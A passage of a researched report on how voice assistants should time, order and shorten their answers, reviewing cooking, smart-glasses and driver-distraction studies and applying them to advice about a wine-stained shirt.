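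About a third of the assistant's 192 replies followed a plain request for the next item, another 9% followed a question about quantities, and 8% followed a request to repeat something. But 24% followed remarks that were neither questions nor commands, such as "okay" or a description of what the participant had just done ("Ends are twisted"). Participants expected the assistant to continue after these remarks.

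"Okay" on its own was a poor signal that a user was ready for the next step. Vtyurina and Fourney counted 60 short remarks of this kind. Only 15 meant that the person was ready to move on, while 32 just acknowledged what the assistant had said and 13 were people talking to themselves to keep the instruction in mind as they worked. An assistant that moved on after every one would have been wrong three times out of four. Timing helps to tell these remarks apart, since people who are only acknowledging an answer often go straight on to ask something else, while people who want the next step wait.

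Requests to repeat can also be ambiguous. One participant asked the assistant to repeat "that" and heard the last ingredient again, but she had meant the whole list.

An assistant with a camera might not need such signals, but the two models that Esteve and colleagues tested on recordings of 45 cooking scenes too often reported that a step was finished when it wasn't. The better one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now several generations old, so newer models may do better. For their main study, the researchers had a person watch the video and decide when to speak.

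In one study, six people aged 63 to 66 each cooked a mushroom omelette. Folding the omelette took 7 to 11 seconds, but heating the oil took 29 to 130 seconds, and cutting the garlic and adding it to the pan took 48 to 106 seconds. A fixed timer could work for the folding but not for the other two steps.

Waiting can also make a session feel slow. Three of the six people heard only instructions, and two of them found the session long and slow. The other three also heard encouragement and food trivia during the pauses, and none of them complained of slowness, though the pacing method was the same. The third person in the instructions-only group said she would not want the assistant to chat more while she cooked. With three people in each group, the comparison is suggestive at best.

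*Cooking with Conversation* (Frummet, Speggiorin and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with 48 cooks. The cooks made almost twice as many remarks to an assistant that volunteered information as to one that only responded, and asked about 1.5 times as many cooking questions. This shows that they were interested, but not that they followed the recipe any better.

Unrequested talk can easily become a nuisance. In tests for *Proactive Conversational Assistant for a Procedural Manual Task*, GPT-5 guided users through furniture assembly and encouraged them after every bout of drilling to keep tightening the remaining screws. Additional training taught smaller models to send fewer needless messages. Most people would probably accept the silence after a brief "tell me when that's done", since it shows that the assistant is waiting on purpose.

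### Phones, watches and glasses

A screen lets users reread a step without asking again, but someone on the move can look at it only briefly. *Positioning Monocular Optical See Through Head Worn Displays in Glasses* (2025) cites research in which people using a phone while walking typically attended to it for about four seconds at a time. That is enough time to read about 16 words at an ordinary speed of around 240 words a minute. This is only a rough guide, because a reader who looks away also needs a moment to find their place again.

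Earlier studies have found that walking affects reading on phones, but it is less clear whether it affects reading on smart glasses, because the wearer can still see the surroundings through the display. In one experiment, Lucero and Vetek showed people very brief social network notifications on glasses as they walked along a busy street, and the notifications did not interfere with their vision. This is encouraging for messages of a few words, but instructions require more reading.

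Where the text appears also matters. *ARTiST* (2024), a paper on simplifying instructions for augmented-reality glasses, reports an experiment by Rzayev and colleagues in which people read while sitting and walking. People reported more effort and understood less when the text was at the top right of their view. A language model rarely controls where its text appears, but it does control the wording, which *ARTiST* says earlier work on such displays largely overlooked.

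A watch can show more text by flashing it one word at a time in the same spot. *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020) describes a test of this method at several speeds and with different text alignments. Readers began to save time at 350 words a minute, but faster speeds increased their workload and impaired their understanding. Alignment made no difference. A small screen therefore calls for a shorter answer, since speeding up a long one makes it harder to understand.

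Symbols can replace some of the words. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey from November, describes four experiments, with 12 to 24 people each, on calendar reminders that wearers read while browsing, finding their way or watching for a signal. A familiar icon shows the type of event, and text or numbers give the details. This suits reminders better than procedures, because few people would recognise an icon for an instruction such as "blot without rubbing".

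Even short instructions can be too much for someone who already knows the task. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested an assistant that shows step-by-step guidance on smart glasses. Eight of the 20 participants had some experience of their task, and one of these eight wanted only a concise reminder of each step and found it intrusive to read the full text every time.

### The shirt over the sink

None of these researchers studied stains, but their results suggest how to help the person holding the stained shirt. A spoken reply could begin, "Blot it with a clean cloth, don't rub, and tell me when you've done that." This gives one action and the only caution it needs. The next step, running cold water through the fabric from the back, can wait until the person has put the cloth down.

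A written answer would probably end with the advice to keep the shirt out of a hot dryer until the stain has gone. If that answer is read aloud, the person may have stopped listening by then, as five of the eleven cooks did, and the stain may already look faint. It is safer to mention the dryer while the water is running. If the assistant later suggests white vinegar, the same reply should give the amount and warn against combining it with chlorine bleach, so that the person hears both before reaching for the bottle.

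Cold water may take ten seconds or several minutes to work, so the assistant should let the person decide when to go on. "Okay" straight after an instruction probably means the person has heard it. "It's still pink" is more useful because it reports the result, so the assistant can suggest more rinsing instead of moving to the next step.

On a watch, the same advice could read "Blot, don't rub. Then cold water from the back. No dryer yet." The wearer can take in those twelve words at a glance. All three instructions can appear together because the wearer can look at them again, whereas a listener would have to remember the second and third while doing the first.

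## Talking to a driver with and without sight of the road

Someone rinsing a shirt can choose when to hear the next step, but a driver often cannot, because a car may pull out in the middle of a sentence. A passenger who sees that car will probably stop talking, while a friend on a hands-free phone keeps talking, unaware of it. The main argument for fitting an assistant's speech to the driving is that if people who know what the driver is facing are safer to talk to, a machine that knows it might be safer too. Several simulator experiments have tested the claim about people, with mixed results. In 2014 a team in Germany tested the claim about machines, using a system that stopped speaking when the driver had to change lanes.

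### Passengers and phone partners

Much of the later work starts from *Passenger and Cell Phone Conversations in Simulated Driving* (2008), by Frank Drews, Monisha Pasupathi and David Strayer. Mackenzie's master's thesis, *An Examination of the Effects of Videophones on Driving and Conversation Performance* (University of Waikato, 2011), describes the experiment in detail. Forty-eight people drove a simulated 26-kilometre stretch of motorway, among cars that often changed speed and lane, and had to leave it after a particular rest area. Each drove half the route in silence and half while talking to a partner, who was either in the car or on the phone. The pairs began by describing a close call that the other person had not heard about, and soon moved on to other topics.

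Drivers on the phone kept to their lane less steadily than drivers with a passenger and were four times as likely to miss the exit. They also left a longer gap to the car in front, which is usually a sign of caution, and their speed was no different. Drivers mentioned the traffic about equally often in both groups, but phone partners mentioned it much less than passengers did. A remark about traffic led to twice as many further turns on the subject when the partner was in the car. Drivers with a passenger talked more slowly as the driving became harder, whereas drivers on the phone talked faster as the difficulty rose from low to moderate.

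The difference in missed exits is the most striking figure, but some of it probably comes from passengers pointing out the exit sign, not from less distracting talk. An assistant without a camera could only make its talk less distracting.

### Partners who could see the road

A passenger both sees the road and sits in the car. Charlton (2009) separated these in *Driving while conversing* by adding a remote partner, who talked to the driver by phone while watching the drive through a window into the simulator. According to Mackenzie, 64 people drove a mainly rural road, modelled on a New Zealand highway, either in silence or while talking to a passenger, an ordinary phone partner or a remote partner who could see the road. The drivers already knew their partners and could talk with them about anything. The drivers met five hazards, including a parked car that pulled out and a one-lane bridge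 with a truck coming off it.

Drivers who were silent or had a passenger approached the hazards more slowly than the others. Those talking to either kind of distant partner reacted later and were closer to hitting the hazard when they did. Drivers on ordinary phone calls had the highest crash rate, and in several cases they did not slow down at all.

Charlton also found that passengers slowed their talk as the driver approached a hazard, which he calls conversation suppression, and that they sometimes warned the driver. People talking to the driver on an ordinary phone did neither. Remote partners who could see the road did a little of both, but not enough to keep the driving from getting worse. However, a summary of the same work from NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, reports that these partners gave some warnings but did not suppress conversation.

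Recordings of the 20 seconds of talk around each hazard suggest why a view of the road was not enough. Partners who could see the road spoke in short stretches, as passengers did, but the drivers talking to them spoke in stretches as long as those of drivers on an ordinary call. Crundall and colleagues (2005) had seen something similar on real roads, where drivers spoke less often at difficult moments even when their passenger wore a blindfold. That evidence is thin, because equipment trouble left usable data from only five pairs. If the pattern holds, drivers talk less at difficult moments partly because the other person is physically there, so a driver may keep talking through a junction even when an assistant times its own speech well.

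In Charlton's second experiment, the caller could not see the road, but the phone emitted warning tones near hazards. In a class exercise from the same course, *PSYC305 Lab1 Instructions*, the tones begin within 300 metres of a hazard, which gives about 11 seconds at 100 km/h. Conversations on this phone resembled those with passengers, and the drivers drove nearly as well as people who were not talking. Charlton concluded that the change in the conversation, rather than the passenger's physical presence, protects the driver.

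The tones might also have helped by warning the driver directly. Someone who hears a warning 300 metres before a hazard can start looking for it, whatever the person on the phone does. The result is encouraging for alert designers, but it doesn't clearly show that the quieter talk made the difference.

### Video of the road and the driver's face

In *Providing Views of the Driving Scene to Drivers' Conversation Partners* (Gaspar, Street and colleagues, 2014), pairs of participants talked freely while one of them drove in a simulator, on a busy highway where other vehicles merged without warning. The partner sat in the car, talked over a hands-free phone, or talked over a hands-free connection while watching live video of the road ahead and the driver's face. The drivers also drove alone.

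Collisions with merging vehicles were common when drivers talked on an ordinary phone. When the other person could see the road on video, collisions fell to the same level as when drivers were alone or had a passenger. With the video, both people also spoke in shorter stretches and talked about the traffic more often and for longer.

The video clearly helped compared with the ordinary phone, but driving alone in silence was probably still safer. The University of Illinois press release *Talking while driving safest with someone who can see what you see* states that drivers had significantly fewer collisions alone than with a passenger, that the ordinary phone more than tripled the likelihood of a collision, and that the video cut collisions by 40 or 50 per cent compared with the phone. If the tripling is relative to driving alone, a driver with a video partner would still have had at least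 one and a half times as many collisions as a silent one. The same team's later paper also mentions a remaining disadvantage.

The later paper, *Characterizing the Effect of Videophone Conversations on Intersection Driving Performance* (Gaspar, Carbonari and colleagues), tested whether the benefit remains when the partner can't see the most important part of the scene. Sixty younger adults (average age 22) and 60 older adults (average age 67) formed pairs of similar age and drove through junctions with stop signs. The video showed the driver and the view straight ahead, but not the cars approaching from left and right.

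Partners with this partial view still mentioned the traffic more than phone partners did. Drivers also waited longer before turning when they were on the phone than when they had a passenger or a video partner, and older and younger drivers benefited equally. The researchers treat a long wait as a sign of slow and possibly impaired decisions, though in heavy traffic it could also be a sign of caution. The type of partner did not affect how often drivers glanced back the other way as they turned, a habit that may prevent crashes at junctions.

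Gaspar and colleagues suggest that knowing a junction is coming up may be enough to make a partner adjust. This fits well with Charlton's tones, which also signaled little more than roughly when to be careful. Gaspar and colleagues add that a partner must be paying attention for this to work, and cite work in which passengers who talked about something other than the driving were about as harmful as phone partners.

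### A system that stops speaking

A machine is not distracted like this, but it needs some signal that the road has become demanding. *Situationally Aware In-Car Information Presentation Using Incremental Speech Generation* (Kousidis, Kennington and colleagues, 2014) presents a system that received that signal directly from a driving simulator. *Better Driving and Recall When In-car Information Presentation Uses Situationally-Aware Incremental Speech* (Kennington, Kousidis and colleagues) later described the same experiment more fully.

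Seventeen people drove in the middle lane of a straight five-lane road for about half an hour. Now and then a gate above the road showed a green light over one lane. The driver had ten seconds to move into that lane, stayed there until a tone sounded, and then returned to the middle, keeping to 60 km/h throughout the manoeuvre. Meanwhile a voice read calendar entries, such as a lunch with Martin on Saturday 17 May from 12:15 to 14:15. Each entry had five details (day, time, activity, place and person), and afterwards another voice asked a true-or-false question about one of them. The driver answered with a button on the steering wheel.

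The adaptive version worked as follows:

1. The voice began an entry a few seconds before the gate came into view.
2. When the gate became visible, the simulator sent a message and the voice stopped.
3. The voice stayed silent while the driver changed lanes and came back. If the driver never completed the manoeuvre, a time limit ended the pause.
4. Once the car was in the middle lane again, the voice resumed from a sensible point instead of the exact place where it had stopped. In the researchers' example, it breaks off partway through "the seventeenth" and restarts with "the seventeenth of May".

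Restarting in this way is harder than pausing a recording. The software planned each sentence as a series of chunks and generated the sound only just before it was due. It could therefore repeat, drop or reword any chunk it had not yet spoken, and give the continuation the intonation of a fresh start.

In the other version, the speech continued through the lane change. For comparison, some gates came with no speech, and some entries came with no lane change. Each driver went through each of the four arrangements 11 times in random order, so nobody could predict which came next.

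| | Failed lane changes | Wrong answers about the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change, no speech | 5.4% (10 of 185) | |
| Lane change, speech paused | 5.2% (9 of 174) | 9.3% (16 of 172) |
| Lane change, speech carried on | 8.3% (15 of 180) | 15.7% (28 of 178) |
| Speech, no lane change | | 6.1% (11 of 180) |

Drivers also took longer to answer the questions when the voice had talked through the manoeuvre. To make the test hard for the pausing version, the researchers asked more often about the day and time, which came early in the sentence and so usually before the interruption.

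The evidence on recall is stronger than the evidence on driving. The driving result rests on six more failed lane changes in about 180 attempts. That difference is significant in the researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between drivers, but in a simple test on the counts alone, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four. The voice did not affect how long drivers took to reach the new lane or how well they held their speed. On this evidence, pausing clearly helps people remember what they hear and probably makes driving a little safer.

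Nine of the 17 drivers preferred the voice that kept talking, three preferred the one that paused, and five had no preference. Some thought the pauses were a malfunction, and most said they wanted more control over when the voice stopped and started. Kennington and colleagues suggest letting the driver decide when the voice resumes, and adding a small cue such as "um" before it starts again.

The simulator reported each gate to the system at the right moment, so the system never had to detect anything, and every demanding moment was of the same kind. Today's assistants speak far more flexibly, and some listen while they talk, so a driver can stop them by saying "hang on". But they still get no signal when driving is about to become demanding. ChatGPT in CarPlay, for instance, can't tell when a junction is coming up.

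### Why the results conflict

Remote partners could see the road in both Charlton's and Gaspar's studies, but Charlton's drivers did badly while Gaspar's did much better. Between the two studies, Mackenzie tried a videophone in the simulator Charlton had used, on a shortened version of the same road.

Mackenzie abandoned a first experiment because people's driving did not resemble driving on real roads. In the second, 24 people drove ten kilometres in a simulator four times, once alone and once each with a passenger, a phone partner and a videophone partner. Half of the drivers had at least ten hours' practice in the simulator. The videophone partner saw the driver's face but not the road ahead, and a recording of passing scenery behind the driver's head made the car appear to be moving. None of the driving measures differed significantly between the videophone and the phone, and the conversations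 were similar. Drivers reacted significantly more slowly to a set of roadworks when talking by videophone than when driving alone.

Most of the drivers never looked at the screen. Mackenzie suspects that this misled their partners, who may have assumed that a driver watching the road was coping well. The partners rated the videophone conversation as interfering least with the driving, though the difference was not significant. The null result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit, since the experiment had only 24 drivers. Even the effect it was trying to copy was hard to detect. When a parked car pulled out, for example, novices drove fastest when they had a passenger beside them, while practised drivers drove slowest when they had one.

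The thesis ends its discussion of the videophone by suggesting that a partner who could see both the driver's face and the road might do better. Gaspar's team tested just that. Mackenzie treats Charlton's experiment as having supplied only the view of the road, which gives a tidy pattern:

| | What the remote partner saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charlton | The road | Some change in the talk, but driving still worse than with a passenger |
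| Mackenzie | The driver's face | No clear difference from an ordinary phone |
| Gaspar, Street and colleagues | The road ahead and the driver's face | Shorter stretches of talk and fewer collisions than on the phone |
| Gaspar, Carbonari and colleagues | The road ahead, without side traffic, and the driver's face | More talk about traffic and quicker turns than on the phone |

Perhaps a partner needs to see both what is happening on the road and how the driver is reacting. That explanation fits all four results, but the experiments differed in other ways. Gaspar's team counted collisions with vehicles that merged ahead, a danger that a partner with a clear view can see as soon as the driver does. Charlton measured speed and reactions on a rural road, partly at places where the driver only had to slow down. Charlton also compared separate groups of drivers, which makes it harder to tell a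 real effect from differences between people. None of the four experiments varied the two views separately while holding everything else constant.

Mackenzie also suggests that passengers may adjust because their own lives depend on the driving. Charlton's result with the tones counts against this, since the tones put the person on the other end of the phone in no more danger.

The evidence conflicts most on whether talking with a passenger is safer than talking on the phone. *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (Caird, Simmons and colleagues, 2018) combined 106 experiments with 4,382 participants. Phone conversations, handheld or hands-free, made drivers slower to react, worse at noticing things and more likely to collide. Conversations with passengers impaired driving in similar ways, and the effects were moderate in both cases. Drivers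 on the phone did little to compensate by slowing down or leaving more space ahead. An earlier analysis of 23 studies, *Examining the impact of cell phone conversations on driving using meta-analytic techniques* (Horrey and Wickens), found much the same, with most of the impairment in reaction time and far less in lane keeping.

Averages like these can hide the difference between passenger and phone conversations, because in many experiments the passengers could not adapt what they said to the driving. Mackenzie reviewed 12 comparisons of passenger and phone talk and found that seven showed no difference. In most of those seven, the conversation could not adapt to the driving. Consiglio and colleagues (2003), for example, had people brake when a red lamp came on while an experimenter asked them scripted questions. A real passenger might well have gone quiet while the driver waited for the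 lamp. In the five comparisons that found a difference, the passenger sat next to the driver and the phones were real, and in most of them the conversation ran freely.

This explanation is plausible, but Mackenzie sorted the studies already knowing their results, and one study does not fit. Rivardo and colleagues (2008) let 79 pairs of students chat freely about holidays, and the drivers did worse with a normal passenger than with one who faced backwards. Caird and colleagues sorted conversations by partner, by setting and by whether the talk was natural or a set task, but not by whether the partner could adjust. Their average is therefore a good estimate of how much talking to a passenger usually impairs driving in an experiment, but a poor guide to the effect of talking to an attentive passenger.

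Timing does not fully explain the harm phone calls do to driving. Hunton and Rose (2005) used trained experimenters who kept every conversation at a steady pace and never looked at the simulation. Phone calls still did more harm than talking with a passenger, and pilots, whose training includes talking by radio, coped with the calls better than other drivers. The other drivers reported spending more effort than the pilots on picturing the face of the person they were talking to. That effort may matter less with an assistant, which has no face to picture.

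### Timing and length

The calendar-entry experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of timing. Both versions gave the same five details, and the one that paused led to better recall because of when it spoke, though it also took longer and sometimes repeated a few words.

The evidence on length is less direct. Charlton's passengers and Gaspar's video partners spoke in shorter stretches, but this does not show that they said less over the whole trip. Mackenzie counted every word spoken in the 20 seconds around each hazard and found no significant difference in the totals for passengers, phones and videophones. A far larger share of the talk with passengers was about the driving, and this was the strongest effect in the thesis. None of these researchers gave drivers a short and a long version of the same complete answer.

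For the driver who asks about a wine stain, the studies support pausing when traffic gets heavy and repeating a few words when resuming after it clears. They also give some reason to speak in short stretches, so that the next chance to pause comes soon. Conversations with a friend in the passenger seat are not much of a guide to whether the whole answer should be one sentence or six.

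## How much an in-car assistant should say

What a driver can take in from a passenger or a person on the phone may differ from what they can take in from a machine. Since 2025, researchers have also tested drivers talking to assistants that run on large language models, in some cases on public roads.

### Gemini Live on the road

In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) had people drive around Bowie, Maryland, while talking to Gemini Live, Google's conversational voice assistant. They recruited 32 drivers to reach a target of 24 and excluded six, some because equipment failed. Two of the five authors work for Google, which paid for the study and had a say in its design and in the decision to publish. The other three work for Exponent, a consulting firm.

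The drivers followed a route on the car's screen throughout, with the voice directions off. Only following the route was the low end of the scale. Drivers also made hands-free phone calls of about a minute and a half, asked Gemini Live single questions (about 35 seconds each) and held longer conversations with it (just over two minutes on average). The high end was a memory task in which drivers heard sums such as "6/3 + 1 = 3", said whether each was true, and heard a short word after each. After two to five rounds, they had to repeat the words in order.

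Monk and colleagues measured cognitive load with the *detection response task*, a standard method in driving research. A small device on the driver's collarbone vibrates every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a switch strapped to a finger. People with little attention to spare press late or not at all. A press counts if it comes between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the vibration starts, and anything else is a miss.

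| | Missed signals | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route guidance only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s |
| Gemini Live, one question | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini Live, conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s |
| Memory task | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s |

Talking to Gemini Live took about as much attention as a phone call. Monk and colleagues conclude that it is comparable to an established, low-risk activity, but the same figures can be read less favorably. Drivers missed about one more signal in every seven during a conversation than with route guidance alone. That puts conversation closer to the memory task, which some drivers said they would not do on the road, than to driving with the route on the screen. The paper also ranks both uses of Gemini Live as less demanding than the memory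 task, although the difference was not statistically significant for single questions.

The drivers did not seem to notice the extra load. Their median rating for mental effort, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1 for route guidance, phone calls and Gemini Live. An assistant therefore can't rely on drivers to report that a conversation is taking up too much attention.

Drivers' load stayed flat as conversations went on. They missed no more signals late in a conversation than early in it, for up to 14 exchanges or six minutes, and their miss rate was nearly the same for single questions as for long conversations. Talking to the assistant seems to add a load that lasts as long as the conversation but doesn't grow with it. However, drivers ended the conversations when they were satisfied, so those who found them tiring could have stopped early and dropped out of the later figures. No one varied the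 length of Gemini Live's answers either.

The route avoided highways, kept to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less, and at times had little traffic. The detection response task is also better at distinguishing very easy tasks from very hard ones than at distinguishing between moderately demanding ones, as Monk and colleagues point out, so they could have missed a modest difference between Gemini Live and a phone call.

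### Crash risk in everyday driving

Comparing an in-car assistant to a phone call is reassuring only if phone calls are fairly safe, and two kinds of research disagree about that. In experiments, hands-free talk slows drivers' reactions. In naturalistic studies, researchers record ordinary trips and compare what drivers were doing before crashes and near-crashes with what they do at other times. Monk and colleagues cite seven such analyses in which conversation, by phone or with a passenger, was not associated with a higher risk. Looking away from the road or handling a device clearly was. Gregory Fitch, one of the two Google authors, led one of the seven analyses.

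One explanation is that drivers choose an easy stretch of road for their calls. This seems more likely than the usual explanation, that they compensate by slowing down, leaving a longer gap or pausing the conversation when the road gets difficult. In their review, Caird and colleagues found that drivers on the phone did little to slow down or leave a longer gap. Experiments usually remove the choice of when to call by telling drivers when to talk, as Monk's did.

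If this is right, the everyday record covers conversations that the driver starts and can stop. It gives much less support to an assistant that speaks unprompted, or that continues a long answer as the driver joins a motorway. The driver may have asked at a sensible moment, but at 60 mph the car travels a mile during a one-minute answer, and road conditions can change before the answer ends.

### What official guidance covers

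The US government has no guidance on how much a voice assistant may say to a driver. In 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, planned to deal first with screens and controls built into cars, then with phones and other portable devices, and finally with voice. It published guidelines for built-in systems in 2013 and proposed guidelines for portable devices in 2016. According to Monk and colleagues, it had published none for voice by January 2026.

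Existing guidelines limit how long drivers look away from the road. A single glance should last no more than two seconds, and the glances for one task should total no more than 12 seconds under NHTSA's guidelines or 20 seconds under those of an American carmakers' association. Researchers apply these limits to voice assistants because they have no others.

Glance limits fit voice poorly because they cannot show whether a driver has understood a sentence, or missed a cyclist while listening to it. In Monk's results, the memory task was the most demanding activity but produced the shortest glances, while route guidance took the least attention and the most looking, largely because it lasted five minutes. A limit on total looking time might still push designers towards short answers, since drivers keep glancing at the screen for as long as a conversation lasts. Single questions to Gemini Live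 met NHTSA's 12-second test, but longer conversations did not, because too many drivers went over the limit.

### Fitting the message to the driver's load

AdaptiveVoice, a navigation system that researchers presented in 2024, tries to use measurements to decide how much detail to give. In a first experiment, twelve people from a university wore a virtual-reality headset and heard directions at five levels of detail. The shortest was "Right", a middle version was "Turn right at James Street", and the longest added the distance and the lane to take. The voice spoke at 145, 184 or 266 words a minute and gave each message once or twice, which made 30 formats. Participants pressed a button to choose the matching turn while doing a number-memory task at five levels of difficulty.

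Afterwards, the twelve participants picked the format they liked best at each level of difficulty. When the memory task was easy, nine wanted detailed directions. When it was hard, ten wanted brief ones. Six also wanted slower speech under heavy load, and eight valued hearing the message again. So busy people wanted fewer facts, but not always less speaking time, since "Turn right" spoken slowly and then repeated can take as long as a fuller sentence spoken once.

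The format also affected how quickly and accurately people responded. But the researchers found no significant interaction between format and load, so there was no clear evidence that the best format depended on how busy a person was. Twelve people may be too few to reveal such a difference. So far, the argument for changing the detail with the load rests on what participants preferred.

The software turns these preferences into a choice. The headset tracks the eyes and pulse and estimates load, *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each level of detail, each speed and each number of repetitions has a cost, and the three chosen options must together cost less than 0.8 − *L*. A driver at 0.3 therefore leaves 0.5 to spend, and a driver at 0.7 leaves only 0.1. Among the combinations that fit, the software picks the one with the highest total score, giving detail a weight of 0.48, speed 0.27 and repetition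 0.25. Each option scores

1 / (e^|*A* − *L*| − 1) + e^(*p* + *h*)

where *A* is the average load recorded for that option in the first experiment, *p* is how often participants chose it, and *h* is the share of earlier messages that already used it. The first part grows steeply as the driver's load nears *A*. It is about 1.5 when the two differ by 0.5, and about 9.5 when they differ by 0.1. The second part favours popular options and ones the driver has been hearing, which keeps the voice from changing style at every junction.

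Thirty people, 26 of whom had driven before, drove a virtual city route with 13 junctions, three of which included an incident, such as a pedestrian stepping out. The study compared AdaptiveVoice with a fixed message of medium detail and speed, spoken once, and tested each with and without arrows projected in the driver's view. Drivers steered more steadily with AdaptiveVoice. Without the arrows, the variance of the steering angle was 1,473, compared with 2,315 for the fixed message. With the arrows, drivers also responded faster, in 1.60 seconds compared with 1.77. The researchers call both gains significant, but the test statistics they report for response time fall slightly short of the usual threshold. The number of collisions did not differ significantly.

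Giving a busy driver less detail can leave out something they need. One driver wanted a longer message at an overpass because they were unsure what the road did after the turn. With directions, drivers often need information most when they are busiest. The researchers suggest simpler but more explicit wording, such as naming the exit to take. A question about a stain doesn't raise this problem, because the answer is no more urgent at a roundabout than on a straight road.

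AdaptiveVoice's longest message is a single sentence, so the results don't show how drivers would cope with a paragraph. The system also needs an estimate of the driver's cognitive load, which today's phone assistants don't have. The researchers suggest that steering movements might one day provide this estimate instead of the headset.

### Progress updates and silence

An assistant can also say too little. Many now carry out tasks with several steps, such as finding an address in an email and planning a charging stop on the way, and the driver has to wait. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of filling that wait. Half of its authors work for BMW, and its 45 participants came from a car company.

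Participants sat in a stationary mock-up of a car and read requests aloud to a scripted assistant. In one version, the assistant acknowledged the request with a click and an on-screen message, then stayed silent until it gave a full report. In the other, it spoke an update about every five seconds and ended with a shorter summary. The tasks took 26 or 45 seconds in both versions. During half the tasks, participants also kept a simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse.

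For the longer task, the updates and summary total about 75 words in the paper's English wording, compared with 50 for the single report. Participants nevertheless rated the version with updates about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale, trusted it slightly more, and reported a task load about 4 points lower out of 100.

Lower frustration accounted for most of that last result, and neither mental demand nor time pressure fell significantly. Kirmayr and colleagues argue that small updates are easier to absorb than one long report, and some participants said so, but the ratings are mainly evidence that people dislike waiting in silence. The researchers did not report how well anyone kept to the lane, and participants found the simulated driving only marginally more demanding than sitting still. Driving through a real junction would be a harder test of how people cope with six interruptions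 in half a minute.

### Detail that shrinks with trust

Participants in Kirmayr and colleagues' study said in interviews afterwards that they would want less detail once the assistant had proved reliable. They would want the detail back when a request was new, ambiguous or risky, such as sending an email, but for a burger stop the assistant could just pick the quicker option. When music was playing or passengers were in the car, some wanted a single summary at the end to avoid repeated interruptions, while others wanted the usual updates. Many asked for a simple way to mute the assistant.

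A Swedish project had built a system of this kind more than a decade earlier. *Safe Speech by Knowledge* (Kronlid, 2013) describes an in-car system that learns which road a driver usually asks about. At first, when the driver requests traffic information, the system asks "What road?" Later it suggests the E6 motorway and waits for a yes. With more evidence, it says "I assume E6" and goes ahead unless the driver objects. Eventually it shows the traffic on the E6 without asking.

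The project set out to make conversations shorter, but its designers decided in workshops that the right amount of dialogue was better than the least. They reasoned that a system that skipped part of its usual exchange for no obvious reason could cause stress. This fits the calendar-entry experiment, where some drivers thought the adaptive voice's pauses were a fault. Seven people drove with a prototype while a hidden person supplied the replies. Kronlid reports that the finished system shortened the dialogue, but the project did not establish that this reduced distraction.

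A reply to a repeated request is also easier to shorten than an answer to a new question. A driver who asks about the E6 every morning already knows what the system has left out, while someone asking about red wine for the first time does not.

### When more talk might help

In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) put 40 drivers in a motion simulator for three drives of about 15 minutes each. One drive had no assistant. In another, an assistant made sympathetic scripted remarks after incidents, such as a car cutting in. In the third, drivers heard the same remarks and could also talk freely with an assistant that ran on GPT-4.

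Drivers wandered about 16% less within their lane during the free conversation than in either of the other drives, and they accelerated and braked more smoothly. Of the 39 drivers whose rankings the researchers could count, 25 liked this version best. Many of the questions had nothing to do with the road, and one driver asked about a method in linear programming.

The result is a poor basis for long answers. Bond and colleagues did not measure cognitive load or reaction time, and talking harms reaction time far more than it harms lane keeping. The route also had no turns. But drivers decided when to start a conversation, and Bond and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen easy moments. Such choices are also the most likely reason phone calls look safer on real roads than in experiments.

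Drowsy drivers may need more conversation. The European Transport Safety Council's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* describes how researchers from the UK and China compared five ways of using a voice assistant on simulated late-night drives. Repeating phrases and answering questions kept drivers more alert and their lane keeping steadier than listening did. So a tired driver seems to benefit more from being prompted to speak than from a long monologue.

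An assistant's manner of speaking also matters. In *Driving with voices* (2025), 84 people in a simulator heard reminders in different speech styles and pitches. A "frozen" style, meaning fixed and ceremonial wording, caused more stress and cognitive load when combined with an alto voice. But in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, Inoshita (2026) concludes from an experiment by Dittrich and colleagues (2025) on conversational style and distraction that natural conversation "is not necessarily safe". A chatty voice may be more pleasant than a stiff one and still take more of the driver's attention.

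### "Say less to drivers"

The best argument for short answers comes from Monk's finding that load stayed the same from the first minute to the sixth. If that holds, a one-minute answer probably takes as much attention at any given moment as a ten-second answer, but for six times as long. A car ahead is then six times as likely to brake suddenly while the driver is listening.

By this argument, an assistant should keep the whole conversation short, even if that sometimes means giving longer answers. Monk and colleagues cite research in which speaking interfered with driving more than listening did. A short reply that leads the driver to ask three more questions may therefore be worse than two complete sentences. Asking the driver to confirm every detail also makes them speak more.

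A good reply to the driver with the wine-stained shirt might be, "That can wait until you've parked. Ask me then and I'll take you through it." It takes a few seconds and needs no response. A longer answer could be dangerous. "Blot it with a clean cloth" is the right first step for someone standing at a sink, but a driver who hears it may look down and reach for a napkin, and the studies of everyday driving link looking away and handling things to crashes. The advice to wait should come first even if the driver asks for the whole method.

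After that, if the driver wants to know why salt is a doubtful remedy and the road is quiet, the assistant can reasonably explain, a sentence or two at a time, pausing whenever the driver asks or needs to attend to traffic. If it has to look something up, it should say so briefly. An assistant that cannot see the road should not bring the subject up again on its own.

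## What to say first in an emergency

The driver with a stained shirt can wait for an answer, but someone with a pan of oil on fire can't, and may act on the first instruction they hear. In an emergency, the order of an answer matters more than its length. A spoken answer of 134 words lasts about 54 seconds at 150 words a minute. If the right instruction comes first, the user can start within a few seconds and the rest does little harm, but if it comes last, they hear it almost a minute late.

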